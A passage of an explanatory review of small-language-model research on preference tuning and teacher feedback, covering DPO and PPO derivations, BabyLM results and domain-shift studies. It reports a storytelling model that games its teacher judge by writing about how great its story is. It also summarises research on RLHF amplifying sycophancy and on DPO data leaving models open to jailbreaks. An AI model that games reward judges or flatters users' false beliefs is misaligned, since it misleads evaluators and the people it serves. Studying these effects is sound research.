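The ratings rose most for students pretrained on 90 or 200 million words. The student pretrained on only 20 million words still scored close to zero after feedback, while the one pretrained on 900 million gained less but ended with the highest ratings. After feedback, the 90-million-word student reached an average total of 2.3, higher than a student pretrained on 500 million words that received no feedback. The team describes 1 million words of interaction as equivalent to 410 million words of ordinary training. This is true only of the ratings, which came from the same teacher that supplied the reward. The stories remained poor. The best one is largely about how great the story is, and Mayer Martins and colleagues note that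 it appeals directly to the teacher's evaluation.

General scores hardly changed. For the student with the most pretraining, BLiMP went from 77.52 to 77.53 per cent and EWoK from 51.36 to 51.41, while the average for the language-understanding tasks fell by 0.7 points. BLiMP stayed flat even though the reward included grammar, so mentioning grammar in a judge's instructions is evidently not enough to change how a model ranks minimal pairs. Readability made up a third of the teacher's rating, and the instructions for it were mostly about grammatical errors. But it was also the hardest criterion to improve, and even the best student rarely scored 2 on it.

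As in the dialogue study, the exception was entity tracking, which rose from 30.3 to 33.1 per cent. Mayer Martins and colleagues think this is because a story requires keeping track of characters and objects. The largest gain on this test in the dialogue study also came from a judge's ratings, which makes the effect a little more credible. But each gain comes from a single training run, and scores on this test are erratic.

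### Feedback on conversation with a teacher

In *Teacher Demonstrations in a BabyLM's Zone of Proximal Development*, Salhan, Gu and colleagues (2025) wanted a model whose replies in multi-turn conversations follow meaningfully from what the other speaker has said. Their starting model did not do this. When asked "What do you like to do in summer?", it began its reply with "What's the matter?"

In the ContingentChat system, a 125-million-parameter student model trained on 100 million words continues a telephone conversation, and a teacher model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, writes a better version of its reply. The teacher's version becomes the chosen response and the student's reply the rejected one. The researchers trained the student on these pairs with CPO and ORPO, which are similar to DPO but do not need a reference model.

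In ContingentChat, tuning appears to improve BLiMP scores, which would contradict the pattern, but much of the gain may come from sequence length, the number of tokens that a model processes at a time in training. The CPO model scored 75.7 per cent and the ORPO model 75.0, while the untuned model listed for comparison scored 70.5. It is unclear whether the two tuned models started from that one. Sequence length has a very large effect in this study, where CPO scored 75.7 with sequences of 1,024 tokens but only 55.6 with 4,096. Salhan, Diehl Martinez and colleagues (2025), in *What is the Best Sequence Length for BABYLM?*, also found that shorter sequences give better BLiMP scores in models of this family. The untuned model's score is closest to that of the tuned models with 2,048-token sequences, which scored 71.4. If it was trained with the same sequence length, tuning added about one point.

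A second experiment allows a cleaner comparison, because Salhan and colleagues tested the student after each of five rounds of tuning. The teacher's language became harder each round. The student's score on BLiMP, which tests grammar, fell from 76.0 after the first round to 75.2 after the last, and its score on EWoK, which tests knowledge, fell from 51.5 to 51.2. The later rounds of feedback did not improve grammar or knowledge, although the experiment does not show what effect the first round had.

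The evidence that tuning improved conversation, the study's own goal, is mixed. On a combined measure of how well a text hangs together, the CPO model with 1,024-token sequences scored 0.496, against 0.425 for the untuned model, but both models with 4,096-token sequences scored lower than the untuned model. People who judged ten conversations found the two 1,024-token models grammatical and cohesive, but not appropriate, concise or coherent. They did not judge an untuned model for comparison.

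ContingentChat also gives a reason to be careful about entity tracking. The two models with 4,096-token sequences scored about 41 per cent on that test, much higher than the others, but were not far above chance on BLiMP. Evidently, a model can score higher on entity tracking without having a better command of language.

### The verdict of the challenge organisers

Charpentier and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about the 2025 BabyLM challenge, for which several of these models were built. They write that interaction with teacher models can produce high-quality language models. Some entries in the interaction track beat its baseline, and the storytelling model was among the challenge's winners.

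Both facts are about how good the finished models were, not how much of their quality came from interaction. In the storytelling study, Mayer Martins and colleagues tested their student before and after the feedback, which makes it possible to separate the two.

| Test | Interaction baseline | Storytelling model before feedback | Storytelling model after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | 72.2 | 77.5 | 77.5 |
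| BLiMP supplement (dialogue and questions) | 61.2 | 56.6 | 56.7 |
| EWoK | 51.9 | 51.4 | 51.4 |
| Entity tracking | 28.1 | 30.3 | 33.1 |

The storytelling model beats the baseline by more than five points on BLiMP, but it already had that whole lead, and nearly half of its lead on entity tracking, before its storytelling training began. Ordinary training choices probably account for these early leads. For example, Mayer Martins and colleagues used a learning rate ten times as high as the one Charpentier and colleagues report for their plain GPT-2 baseline. The learning rate sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters.

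The interaction baseline was not a demanding standard either. Although its teacher's feedback covered grammar, the baseline scored 2.7 points lower on BLiMP than the plain GPT-2 baseline, which had trained only on next-word prediction. The two models trained on different text and for a different number of passes, so the feedback may not have caused the lower score, but the comparison shows no clear benefit from it.

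Charpentier and colleagues found that, across the whole challenge, scores were generally higher in the 100-million-word track without teachers than in the interaction track. This was despite a rule that let models in the interaction track learn from up to 100 million words they had generated themselves, in addition to 100 million words from outside. The organisers' conclusion is correct in that a model trained with a teacher can be good, but the published scores do not show that the teacher made it better at grammar or world knowledge.

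### All the studies side by side

| Study | Feedback | Model | Result on the trained goal | Result on general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padovani and colleagues | Real replies preferred to random ones (DPO) | 135 million parameters, 10 million words | Dialogue test up from 64.3 to 68.4 | BLiMP, Zorro and EWoK flat or slightly down |
| Stöpler and colleagues | Listener answers correctly from the speaker's summary | Small speaker model, near chance on BLiMP | Reward up, with copying or telegraphic style | BLiMP flat |
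| Nikolaus and Fourtassi | Predicted clarification requests | Small models trained on child-directed speech | Free speech more grammatical | Grammar benchmarks flat |
| Liu and colleagues, natural rewards | Four kinds of caregiver response | Two-layer GPT-2, up to 10 million words | Free speech from 9.2 points less grammatical to 7.7 points more | BLiMP and Zorro flat |
| Liu and colleagues, topline | Reward model trained on BLiMP and Zorro | The same | BLiMP and Zorro up | Free speech more grammatical |
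| Zhao and colleagues | Story quality | Small BabyLM models | Not compared here | No improvement on minimal pairs |
| Mayer Martins and colleagues | Teacher's ratings of stories | GPT-2 small, 90 million words | Ratings up | BLiMP and EWoK flat, entity tracking up 2.8 points |
| Salhan and colleagues | Teacher's edits preferred to own replies | 125 million parameters, 100 million words | Cohesion mixed, replies still not appropriate | No clear gain from tuning |
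| Charpentier and colleagues, interaction baseline | Teacher's rewrites preferred to own text | GPT-2 small, 100 million words | No separate test | BLiMP 2.7 points below the plain baseline |

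## What does the training signal teach, and what does it leave alone?

Across the studies of communicative feedback, only one reward clearly raised scores on BLiMP and Zorro, and its designers had built it from the sentences in those two tests. Part of the explanation may be that preference fine-tuning changes a model in response to differences between better and worse replies, so it has little direct effect on properties that don't differ between them. The formulas for DPO and PPO show how small that effect is and where the exceptions come from.

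### The DPO loss and its gradient

A loss is a number that training tries to reduce. For one prompt with a chosen and a rejected reply, *Direct Preference Optimization* defines it as

loss = −log σ(*m*)

*m* = β × [log (P(chosen) ÷ P₀(chosen)) − log (P(rejected) ÷ P₀(rejected))]

P is the probability that the model in training gives to a reply after the prompt, and P₀ is the probability from the frozen reference model. Each logarithm measures how far training has raised or lowered that reply's probability. Multiplying it by β gives the reply's implicit reward. The constant β is the strength of the KL penalty in the objective from which DPO derives. The margin *m* is the chosen reply's implicit reward minus the rejected one's. The logistic function σ(*m*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᵐ) turns the margin into a number between 0 and 1. At the first step the two models are identical, so *m* is 0, σ(*m*) is 0.5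 and the loss is about 0.69. The loss approaches zero as the margin grows.

The gradient tells how the loss changes with each parameter. Training takes a small step in the opposite direction, which is

β × σ(−*m*) × [∇log P(chosen) − ∇log P(rejected)]

The first term in the brackets is the direction that raises the chosen reply's probability fastest, and subtracting the second lowers the rejected reply's probability. The pair's weight, σ(−*m*), starts at 0.5, rises towards 1 if the model comes to rank the pair the wrong way round, and shrinks towards 0 once the model separates the two replies well. At a margin of 3 it is about 0.05. In the experiments in *Direct Preference Optimization*, a version of the method without this weight could make the model degenerate.

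The formula has no term for grammar or knowledge, so DPO can affect them only through the difference in the brackets.

### An example with two features

In a toy model invented to illustrate this, training can adjust only two numbers, a weight on relevance and a weight on grammaticality, which both start at zero. A reply's relevance is 1 if it fits the previous turn, and its grammaticality is 1 if it is well formed. Otherwise, each value is 0. The model multiplies each value by its weight, adds the results to the logarithm of the reply's starting probability, and converts the totals into probabilities that sum to one.

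The rescaling is the same for both replies because they answer the same prompt, so it drops out of the difference in the brackets. What remains is the chosen reply's features minus the rejected reply's. Take a pair in which only the chosen reply is relevant but both are grammatical, and let β be 0.1 and the learning rate 1. The first update adds

- 0.1 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.05 to the weight on relevance
- 0.1 × 0.5 × 0 = 0 to the weight on grammaticality.

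If every pair is like this one, the weight on grammaticality stays at zero however long training lasts. If instead 90 per cent of the chosen replies and 70 per cent of the rejected ones were grammatical, the average first update on grammaticality would be 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.01, a fifth of the update on relevance.

In this toy model, a higher weight on relevance can make the model's freely generated text more grammatical even when the weight on grammaticality is zero. It does so if the model's relevant replies happen to be better formed than its irrelevant ones. But two equally relevant sentences that differ only in grammar keep exactly the same ratio of probabilities, so the model's performance on minimal pairs does not change.

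### Why random replies cancel out grammar

Real children make mistakes, so many pairs in the dialogue study must differ in grammar. A single pair may push the model towards or away from grammatical replies. But when the rejected replies come from the same pool as the chosen ones, each kind of mistake is equally common in both. Every pair has the same weight of 0.5 at the start of training, so the pushes average out to zero. The same is true of any other property of the reply alone, such as its length, its tense or the rarity of its words. Only properties that depend on the match between reply and prompt still have an effect after averaging.

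Later in training the weights differ from pair to pair, so the cancellation is no longer exact. For example, if replies that fit well also tend to be more grammatical, the model will separate the pairs with those replies early. Those pairs will then carry less weight, and the remaining pairs may push slightly the other way.

A related argument concerns what DPO would learn with unlimited data and a flexible enough model. Suppose that one of two replies, A and B, really followed a remark and the other was drawn at random. The odds that A is the real one depend on how A's probability after the remark, divided by its probability in general, compares with the same ratio for B. The logarithm of this ratio is called pointwise mutual information, and DPO's implicit reward would converge to it, apart from a constant for each prompt. A missing verb makes a child's reply rarer both after the remark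 and in general, by roughly the same factor, so the ratio hardly changes. *PMIScore* (2026) applies this principle by training a small network on true and randomly matched dialogue pairs to estimate the mutual information of a remark and a response. On artificial data with known true values, its estimates ranked pairs more accurately than those of three other methods in almost all settings.

The DPO run on real replies comes close to these conditions, since children produced both replies in every pair. The pools don't match perfectly because the team filtered against repeating the caregiver's words, but that filter has no obvious connection with grammar. So training on these data should leave the grammar score flat, even if everything works as intended.

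### When another model writes the chosen replies

The cancellation fails in the second DPO dataset, where Llama-3.2-3B wrote the chosen replies and the rejected ones were still children's utterances. Any feature that distinguishes Llama's writing from transcribed child speech therefore differs, on average, between chosen and rejected replies. Length may be one such feature, since Padovani and colleagues could not match it in this set. Spelling may be another. In the eight sample pairs printed in the paper, three chosen replies contain the pronoun "I", always in lower case, as in "i can do it!", and three rejected replies contain it, always capitalized. Llama does use capitals in other samples, so this difference may not hold across the whole set.

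We can see the consequence by adding a third feature to the toy model, with value 1 if Llama wrote the reply and 0 if a child did. This feature differs in every pair, so the first update adds 0.05 to its weight, at least as much as relevance gets. The margin then grows quickly, which lowers the pair's weight σ(−*m*). The model also learns relevance more slowly as a result, because the pair's weight multiplies every feature's update. A preference for Llama's style doesn't help on the dialogue test, because children produced both replies.

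This would explain why the margin grew faster with machine-written replies while the test score rose by only 0.6 points. It also fits the sharp fall in the reading-time scores after that run. But this explanation is an inference from the formula, and nobody has tested it on these data.

Padovani and colleagues read the result differently. They take the fast-growing margin as a sign of a starker contrast between the two replies, and they suggest that Llama's replies may be more grammatical and more varied than children's but are poor examples of real interaction. On that view, the problem is the content of the chosen replies. Both explanations could be true. Using Llama's answers to other remarks as the rejected replies would help to separate them, because it would remove the style clue. If the dialogue score then rose by much more than 0.6 points, style was probably the main obstacle; otherwise,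 the content of the chosen replies would be the more likely one.

The nearest tested parallel comes from safety training. *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) ran DPO on six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using the same 10,000 prompts but replies from different sources. It then measured how often each model gave a fully harmful answer to 100 jailbreaking prompts, which try to get around a model's safety training. When GPT-4o wrote the chosen replies and the model wrote the rejected ones, the loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps, yet the models gave fully harmful answers to between 30 and 66 per cent of the prompts. When the model wrote both replies and a reward model picked the better one, the loss fell slowly and the range was 1 to 29 per cent. A simple linear classifier could tell GPT-4o's replies from the model's own with almost no overlap.

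Wang and colleagues conclude that the models learned superficial cues, but they could not identify which ones. For one of the mixed datasets, in which people had selected the chosen replies, they matched the average length of chosen and rejected replies, removed formatting marks, and kept only pairs with equal relevance. The rate of harmful answers went from 51 per cent to 49, 60 and 53 respectively. Length, which is also the most obvious candidate in the dialogue data, was therefore not the main cause in theirs. They also found that pairs a classifier can hardly separate are not ideal either, perhaps because they carry too little signal about safety.

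Developers often avoid the problem by generating both replies with the same model and settings. *Icon²* (2025) defends this practice on the grounds that differences in how replies are generated can lead DPO to optimize superficial features. ContingentChat and the BabyLM interaction baseline instead paired chosen replies written by a teacher with rejected replies written by the student. The teacher's text was presumably more grammatical, so grammar should not have cancelled out between the two replies, and training should have improved it. Cancellation therefore cannot explain why neither system showed a clear gain on BLiMP, though a style shortcut is one possible reason.

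### What a reward changes

PPO needs a different calculation because it has no fixed pairs. The model tries to earn a high average reward while the KL penalty, with strength β, holds it near its starting point. *Direct Preference Optimization* gives the known solution to this problem:

new P(reply) = starting P(reply) × exp(reward ÷ β) ÷ Z

The number Z makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to one. If β is 2 and one reply's reward is 1 higher than another's, the first reply's probability relative to the second's rises by a factor of e^0.5, or about 1.65. A reply that the starting model would never give still has zero probability, whatever its reward.

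It follows that a reward can change any property that happens to go along with it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived an exact expression for the shift, which takes a simple form when the reward is weak compared with the penalty. For any property *g* of a reply,

change in the average of *g* ≈ Cov(*g*, reward) ÷ β

(Their paper uses β for the inverse, so it multiplies by β.) The covariance measures how much *g* and the reward rise and fall together across the starting model's replies to the same prompt. It equals their correlation times both their standard deviations.

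Suppose 80 per cent of a model's replies are grammatical. Scored as 1 or 0, grammaticality then has a standard deviation of 0.4. If its correlation with a communicative reward is 0.1, the reward's standard deviation is 1, and β is 2, the expected change is 0.1 × 0.4 × 1 ÷ 2 = 0.02, so the grammatical share rises from 80 to about 82 per cent. With this correlation, grammatical replies receive an average reward only 0.25 higher than ungrammatical ones. If their average reward were 0.25 lower instead, the share would fall to about 78 per cent. Liu and colleagues compared caregiver rewards and found that some raised the grammaticality of free speech and others lowered it, as one would expect if the rewards' correlations with grammaticality differ in sign.

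The formula also implies that training can change a property very little if the replies barely differ in it. Under the same assumptions, a model that is already grammatical 99 per cent of the time would gain only half a percentage point.

Shapira and colleagues tested the prediction on sycophancy, which they define as agreement with a user's false belief. For each question, they collected 64 answers that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models. The endorsing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. The researchers then sampled several answers to each question from a model and kept the one with the highest reward. With more samples, sycophancy rose on the questions where endorsing answers had scored higher and fell on the others. This result confirms the direction of the effect when answers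 are selected by reward, but it does not show how large the shift would be in a model trained with PPO. Shapira and colleagues warn that under strong optimization, rare answers with extreme rewards can reverse the direction that the averages predict.

### Why free speech moves before minimal pairs

In the ideal solution, the reward would affect minimal pairs too. The log of the ratio between two sentences' probabilities would shift by the difference in their rewards, divided by β. But PPO computes rewards only for text the model produces during training, and the model hardly ever produces the sentences in BLiMP. If it gave each of the eight tokens in a test sentence a probability of 1 in 50, it would produce that sentence about once in 39 trillion attempts. The first three PPO runs in the dialogue study each used 220,000 caregiver remarks. PPO would therefore never compute a reward for the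 test sentence, and the sentence's probability could change only as a side effect of changes to other text.

Pass-or-fail scoring also makes small side effects hard to see. Suppose the ungrammatical sentence leads by 2 in log probability, the grammatical one would earn 0.5 more reward, and β is 2. Even if training reached its optimum, the gap would shrink by only 0.5/2 = 0.25, to 1.75, and the model would still fail the item. By contrast, the grammatical share of the model's freely generated text rises whenever probability moves from ungrammatical replies to grammatical ones, however small the shift.

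A model can also raise that share by keeping to safe patterns, without changing how it ranks any test sentence. Liu and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning acts directly only on the errors a model produces, and the benchmarks may test for others. They therefore think it is too early to conclude from their flat results that the models learned nothing more general.

The gains from their topline reward show, however, that side effects on unspoken sentences can be large when the reward tracks grammar closely.

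### What shared parameters add

Both derivations assume the model can adjust each property, or each reply, separately. But a neural network uses the same parameters for all text, so an update that makes one text more likely also changes the probabilities of others.

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) breaks this influence into three factors. One is the push that the loss exerts on the training example. Another adjusts for the model's current probabilities, which have to sum to one. The last measures how similarly the model's predictions for the two texts depend on its parameters, so that a push on one carries over to the other. For example, training a digit-recognition network on a picture of a 4 also raises the probability it assigns to 4 when shown a 9, because the two look alike. In the toy model above, the carry-over between relevance and grammaticality is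 zero by construction, but in a real network it probably isn't.

To see how training on some replies affects others, Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia and Qwen models of 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 examples from two common preference datasets. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the probability of replies that were not in the training data, such as rewordings of the chosen and rejected replies. During direct preference optimization (DPO), rewordings of the chosen reply lost probability more slowly than rewordings of the rejected one, so the preference also applied to replies the models were not trained on.

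But all of these replies lost probability, including the chosen ones. DPO only requires the chosen reply to become more likely relative to the rejected one, so both can lose probability. The lost probability went to the tokens that were already most likely, whose log probability rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect and show that it is worst when the rejected reply was already improbable. A random reply such as "put my dress down" after "what is it?" is presumably improbable, and the dialogue team trained on such replies for ten passes. Squeezing may therefore have contributed to the small losses on Zorro, although nobody has tested this.

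PPO also departs from its ideal solution. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning in practice takes small steps on shared parameters, often with little or no KL penalty, so training on one prompt changes the replies to others. Even with separate parameters for each prompt, the result would differ from the ideal solution. When two replies have equal reward, the one that is already more probable gains faster, whereas the ideal solution keeps their ratio constant. Training can therefore narrow a model's output to the phrases it already uses most, even if they earn no extra reward.

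The derivations therefore predict that the training signal will not directly change the model's grammar, though grammar could still change indirectly. Experiments are needed to measure how large the indirect changes are.

### How far tuning moves a model

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, measured such side effects in larger models. They trained copies of Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use, some by supervised fine-tuning and others by GRPO, a relative of PPO. The GRPO reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with no KL penalty. They tried dozens of settings for each method and tested the models on six unrelated benchmarks, including MMLU. When the two methods did equally well on the new task, reinforcement learning left the benchmark scores nearly unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them substantially.

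The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the tuned and original models, measured on prompts from the new task. A curve based on this number accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition network, on which the team could run hundreds of experiments, and 71 per cent in the language models. The size of the change in the parameters was a much poorer predictor, accounting for 34 to 58 per cent of the variation in the small network.

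Reinforcement learning keeps the model close to the original because it reweights answers the model already gives, whereas supervised fine-tuning pulls it towards text from elsewhere. To test this explanation, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry questions. The two that trained on the model's own answers caused little forgetting, whether or not they also made wrong answers less likely. SimPO, a relative of DPO, used fixed correct and incorrect answers from other sources and caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning also changed the model's internal representations of unrelated Wikipedia paragraphs less. Their similarity to the original model's representations was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning, where 1 means unchanged.

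For reward-based training, flat general scores are therefore the normal outcome even without a KL penalty, at least in a model of this size. The finding shows that a model doesn't lose its existing abilities when it changes little, but not whether a larger change in a helpful direction would have improved its scores.

This explanation also fits the small dialogue model only loosely. DPO trained llamalogue on fixed replies, while PPO trained it on replies it generated itself, so PPO should have done less damage. But Zorro scores fell by similar amounts after both, although the comparison is weak because there was only one run of each kind. Measuring the KL divergence between each tuned version and the original llamalogue would show whether some runs moved the model much further than others.

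## How much is due to narrow data and weak starting models?

The DPO run on real replies used 245,480 tokens of text, while llamalogue's pretraining corpus held 10 million words, at least 40 times as much. So the flat grammar and knowledge scores may be due less to the training signal than to the data or the starting model. The tuning data may not cover what the general tests measure. Llamalogue's training data as a whole may be too narrow, since even its pretraining text is all talk with children. Or the model may be too weak for feedback to improve. All three explanations could be partly true, but different evidence bears on each.

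### What the tuning data contain

Padovani and colleagues built 18,000 training pairs, which average about 14 tokens each. The model has even less to learn from than this small amount of text suggests, because DPO makes one comparison per pair, while pretraining corrects the model at every token.

But the amount of data is probably not the main problem. In their study of caregiver rewards, Liu and colleagues ran PPO for up to 6,000 steps with batches of 1,024 utterances. That is up to about 6 million scored utterances, for models previously trained on at most 10 million words. BLiMP and Zorro scores still did not reliably rise under any of the natural rewards.

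The content of the pairs matters more. In BLiMP, "Which is John fixing bikes?" breaks an island constraint, a restriction on which phrases a question word can move out of. A model could learn this constraint from many questions like "Which bikes is John fixing?", but a child's reply of a few words seldom has that form, and no pair contrasts the correct version with the faulty one. Padovani and colleagues point out that judging whether a reply fits takes a different kind of knowledge from recognising island effects.

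The pairs also teach few facts. Learning to prefer "there's a dog" to "there's the sports" doesn't teach a model where a piano is after Ali turns left. Some pairs must contain a little knowledge, for example if a mother asks what cows eat and the child says "grass". But EWoK tests social, physical and spatial knowledge, and a few thousand short family exchanges can cover very little of it.

Models trained on narrow text can still improve. The topline reward of Liu and colleagues raised BLiMP and Zorro scores although the learners had read only caregivers' speech. Reward scores can therefore give a model information about rare constructions even when the text it reads and writes is narrow, though a reward for appropriate replies doesn't provide this information.

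### The narrow register of talk with children

Llamalogue scored 9.5 points higher on Zorro than on BLiMP (65.5 against 56.05), but its child-level vocabulary is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The challenge baseline, which was trained on a mixed corpus, also did better on Zorro, by 5.5 points. Zorro is evidently easier for both models, so llamalogue's unusual training data can explain only about 4 points of its gap. Llamalogue also trails the baseline by 12 points on Zorro, where vocabulary should not hold it back. These comparisons are rough because the baseline was trained on ten times as much text.

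Studies of pretraining on child-directed speech alone have given mixed results. The early ones were encouraging. According to Padovani and colleagues, Huebner's BabyBERTa, with 5 million parameters and 5 million words of such speech, matched RoBERTa-base on Zorro, even though RoBERTa-base had 125 million parameters and 30 billion words of training text. In *Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?* (2024), Feng, Goodman and Frank found that models trained only on child-directed speech did slightly worse on Zorro than models trained on other text, and far worse on tests of word similarity. *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models* (2025) reports that Wikipedia was the better training text on many grammar tests in English, French and German.

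*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) compared results across studies and found no consistent effect of child-directed speech. GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words of either CHILDES or Wikipedia got the same BLiMP score, while in another study a child-oriented mixture did better than Wikipedia. These studies can only be compared loosely because their architectures and test procedures differ. But if child-directed speech generally has so little effect on BLiMP scores, it may not be the main reason llamalogue started so low.

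### Two papers from October 2026

If narrow data are the problem, more varied data should help. In *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models*, Feng and Frank (2026) tested a version of this idea in pretraining. They trained small GPT-2 models on transcripts from BabyView, a set of recordings made at home from the child's point of view. Each training set had 100,000 words, drawn from 1, 3, 10 or 18 children. They measured how well the models predicted unseen transcripts from all the children combined, in bits per word (fewer is better).

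Prediction improved as the number of children increased. The slope Feng and Frank report implies an improvement of about 0.36 bits per word from one child to 18. Zorro and BLiMP scores showed no clear trend. In a second experiment with 250,000 words, one way of scoring Zorro showed a small benefit from variety, but the main Zorro score and BLiMP did not. Feng and Frank therefore don't claim that variety never helps grammar.

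They also trained 144 models, each on text from one child's surroundings. Each child's models predicted talk from that child's home better than talk from other homes, by 0.77 bits per word on average. About 95 per cent of this advantage came from words that the training text lacked, which made up only 6 per cent of the words tested. A simple model that counts sequences of up to five words reproduced most of the pattern across children. So the specialisation is mostly in vocabulary and common phrases. The models' grammar scores varied little from child to child.

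Ordinary next-token prediction, with no preferences involved, improved a measure that matched the training goal but left scores on general grammar tests flat, as had already happened during llamalogue's pretraining. The preference objective is therefore not necessary to produce this pattern. The experiment also gives little reason to expect that replies from more families would fix it, although models trained on only 100,000 words are too limited to settle the point.

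Bunzeck and Padovani compared real conversations with TinyDialogues, a large set of child-adult dialogues that Feng, Goodman and Frank generated with GPT-4. Between 51 and 83 per cent of the synthetic utterances contain at least two predicates, against 9 to 27 per cent in real conversations. Models trained on TinyDialogues have sometimes done better on benchmarks than models trained on CHILDES, and Bunzeck and Padovani suggest that the synthetic dialogues' unnaturally complete and complex sentences may be the reason. If so, the benchmarks favour a more written style, which would support the register explanation.

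Bunzeck and Padovani didn't train models to test their suggestion, and Feng and Frank's results point partly the other way. At matched sizes, models trained on the real BabyView transcripts generally scored higher on Zorro than models trained on synthetic dialogue. Much of the lead came from words like "any" and "ever", which need a suitable context such as a negation. The synthetic text did better on quantifiers and often on word similarity. But Feng and Frank used the dialogues written for a two-year-old, the only part of TinyDialogues in which fragments are anywhere near as common as in real talk. The dialogues for older children would provide a better test. Together, the two papers suggest that the kind of text affects which parts of grammar a model learns, but they don't show that one register is better for grammar overall.

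### How much pretraining is enough?

A model may need some competence before feedback can help it. In the study by Liu and colleagues, the rewards had erratic effects on free speech after 100,000 words of pretraining and much more consistent effects from 1 million words on. Further pretraining did not make the effects larger, and even the gain from structural alignment was slightly smaller at 10 million words than at 1 million.

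The threshold also depends on the task. *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* first tried the summary game with a T5 model trained from scratch on 70 million tokens of web text. It alternated the game with ordinary language modelling and removed the length penalty to make success easier. The reward did not rise in any of four runs, and the output soon turned into nonsense. The reward rose only with the published T5 model, which had been trained on far more text. So 70 million tokens were too few for summarising passages, although 1 million words were enough for completing short utterances under a caregiver reward. In the storytelling study, the threshold was between 20 and 90 million words.

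World knowledge seems to need more text than grammar does. *Baby Scale* (Feng, Tan and Frank, 2026) trained models on transcripts from 20 BabyView families, first separately and then together.

| GPT-2 small trained on | Tokens | Zorro | COMPS | EWoK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One family (average of 20) | 142,000 | 55.2% | 50.1% | 50.2% |
| All 20 families | 2.8 million | 67.1% | 50.5% | 50.1% |

Training on twenty times as much text raised the grammar score by 12 points but left both knowledge scores at chance. Those scores rose when Feng and colleagues trained on 10 to 200 million tokens of TinyDialogues. They suspect that conversations at home contain too little about the wider world. Llamalogue had more text than the BabyView models, but its EWoK score was also at chance, so it probably had hardly any knowledge of this kind for preference tuning to bring out.

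A weak starting model is a less convincing explanation for the lack of improvement in grammar. The storytelling student started at 77.5 per cent on BLiMP, far above chance, and still did not improve. The best models Bazin and colleagues reviewed reached 81 per cent with 10 million words and 86 per cent with 100 million, so there was room to improve.

Still, all these models may be unable to learn some constructions. Bazin and colleagues report that GPT-2 models trained on 10 to 50 million words hardly beat chance on question formation, whether the text was child-oriented or from Wikipedia. A model that doesn't learn a rule from tens of millions of words is unlikely to learn it from a few thousand pairs that never illustrate it.

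### Five preference methods outside their training domain

Researchers can use larger models to test the effect of a narrow domain when the starting model is competent. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B on preferences from one domain and tested them on another. It compared five methods: DPO, ORPO and KTO, which use fixed data, and PPO and GRPO, which train on the model's own replies. KTO learns from replies individually marked as desirable or undesirable instead of from pairs.

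In the first task, models learned to summarise Reddit posts and then summarised news articles. In the second, they learned from answers to engineering questions and then answered cooking questions. In the third, they learned from safety preferences about cybercrime and then faced requests involving violence. For the first two tasks, GPT-5-nano compared each output with a human-written one, and the score is the percentage of comparisons in which it preferred the model's output.

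The losses were largest in summarisation. These are results for Llama:

| Training | Reddit | News | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0 | 16.0 | 29.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on Reddit | 59.6 | 36.1 | 23.5 |
| DPO on Reddit | 89.9 | 58.1 | 31.8 |
| GRPO on Reddit | 62.6 | 58.8 | 3.8 |
| PPO on Reddit | 44.3 | 59.7 | −15.4 |
| DPO on Reddit with a teacher's summaries | 90.5 | 62.9 | 27.6 |
| DPO on news with a teacher's summaries | 95.8 | 78.5 | 17.3 |

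Karouzos and colleagues conclude that methods using fixed data specialise too much in their training domain. The gap between Reddit, the training domain, and news was 25.7 points for ORPO and 38 for KTO when it skipped the supervised stage. But these gaps overstate how much transfer was lost, because the untrained model already had a gap of 29. Compared with that model, the DPO model gained 45 points on Reddit and 42 on news, which shows substantial transfer. DPO, GRPO and PPO ended within two points of one another on news and differed mainly on Reddit, where DPO did far better. PPO made the Reddit summaries worse than supervised fine-tuning had, so its negative gap is not a sign of better transfer. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the worse summaries partly to PPO's unstable training.

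For cooking questions, the gaps were within about 8 points in either direction. They were this small partly because the judge was lenient. Models trained on engineering answers tended to answer cooking questions as if they were engineering problems, explaining, for instance, how vegetables under a roasting turkey soak up fat and prevent smoke. When the team told the judge to penalise answers in the wrong style, models trained only on engineering lost 3 to 4 points.

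In the safety task, Karouzos and colleagues found that training on cybercrime did little to make responses to requests about violence safer, but it often did little for cybercrime requests either. GRPO raised Llama's share of safe responses from 38.4 to 43.9 per cent on cybercrime and from 32.9 to 39.5 per cent on violence, so the small gain carried over in full.

The most effective remedy was pseudo-labelling. A larger teacher model wrote responses to prompts from the new domain, and training treated these as preferred over the original human-written responses. For news summaries, this raised DPO's score from 58.1 to 78.5. To test whether the gain came from the teacher's quality or the new domain, the team also had the teacher summarise Reddit posts. This raised the news score by only 4.8 points, so most of the benefit came from using news. A tenth of the synthetic data worked almost as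 well as all of it (77.1 against 78.5 for DPO), which again suggests that coverage matters more than volume.

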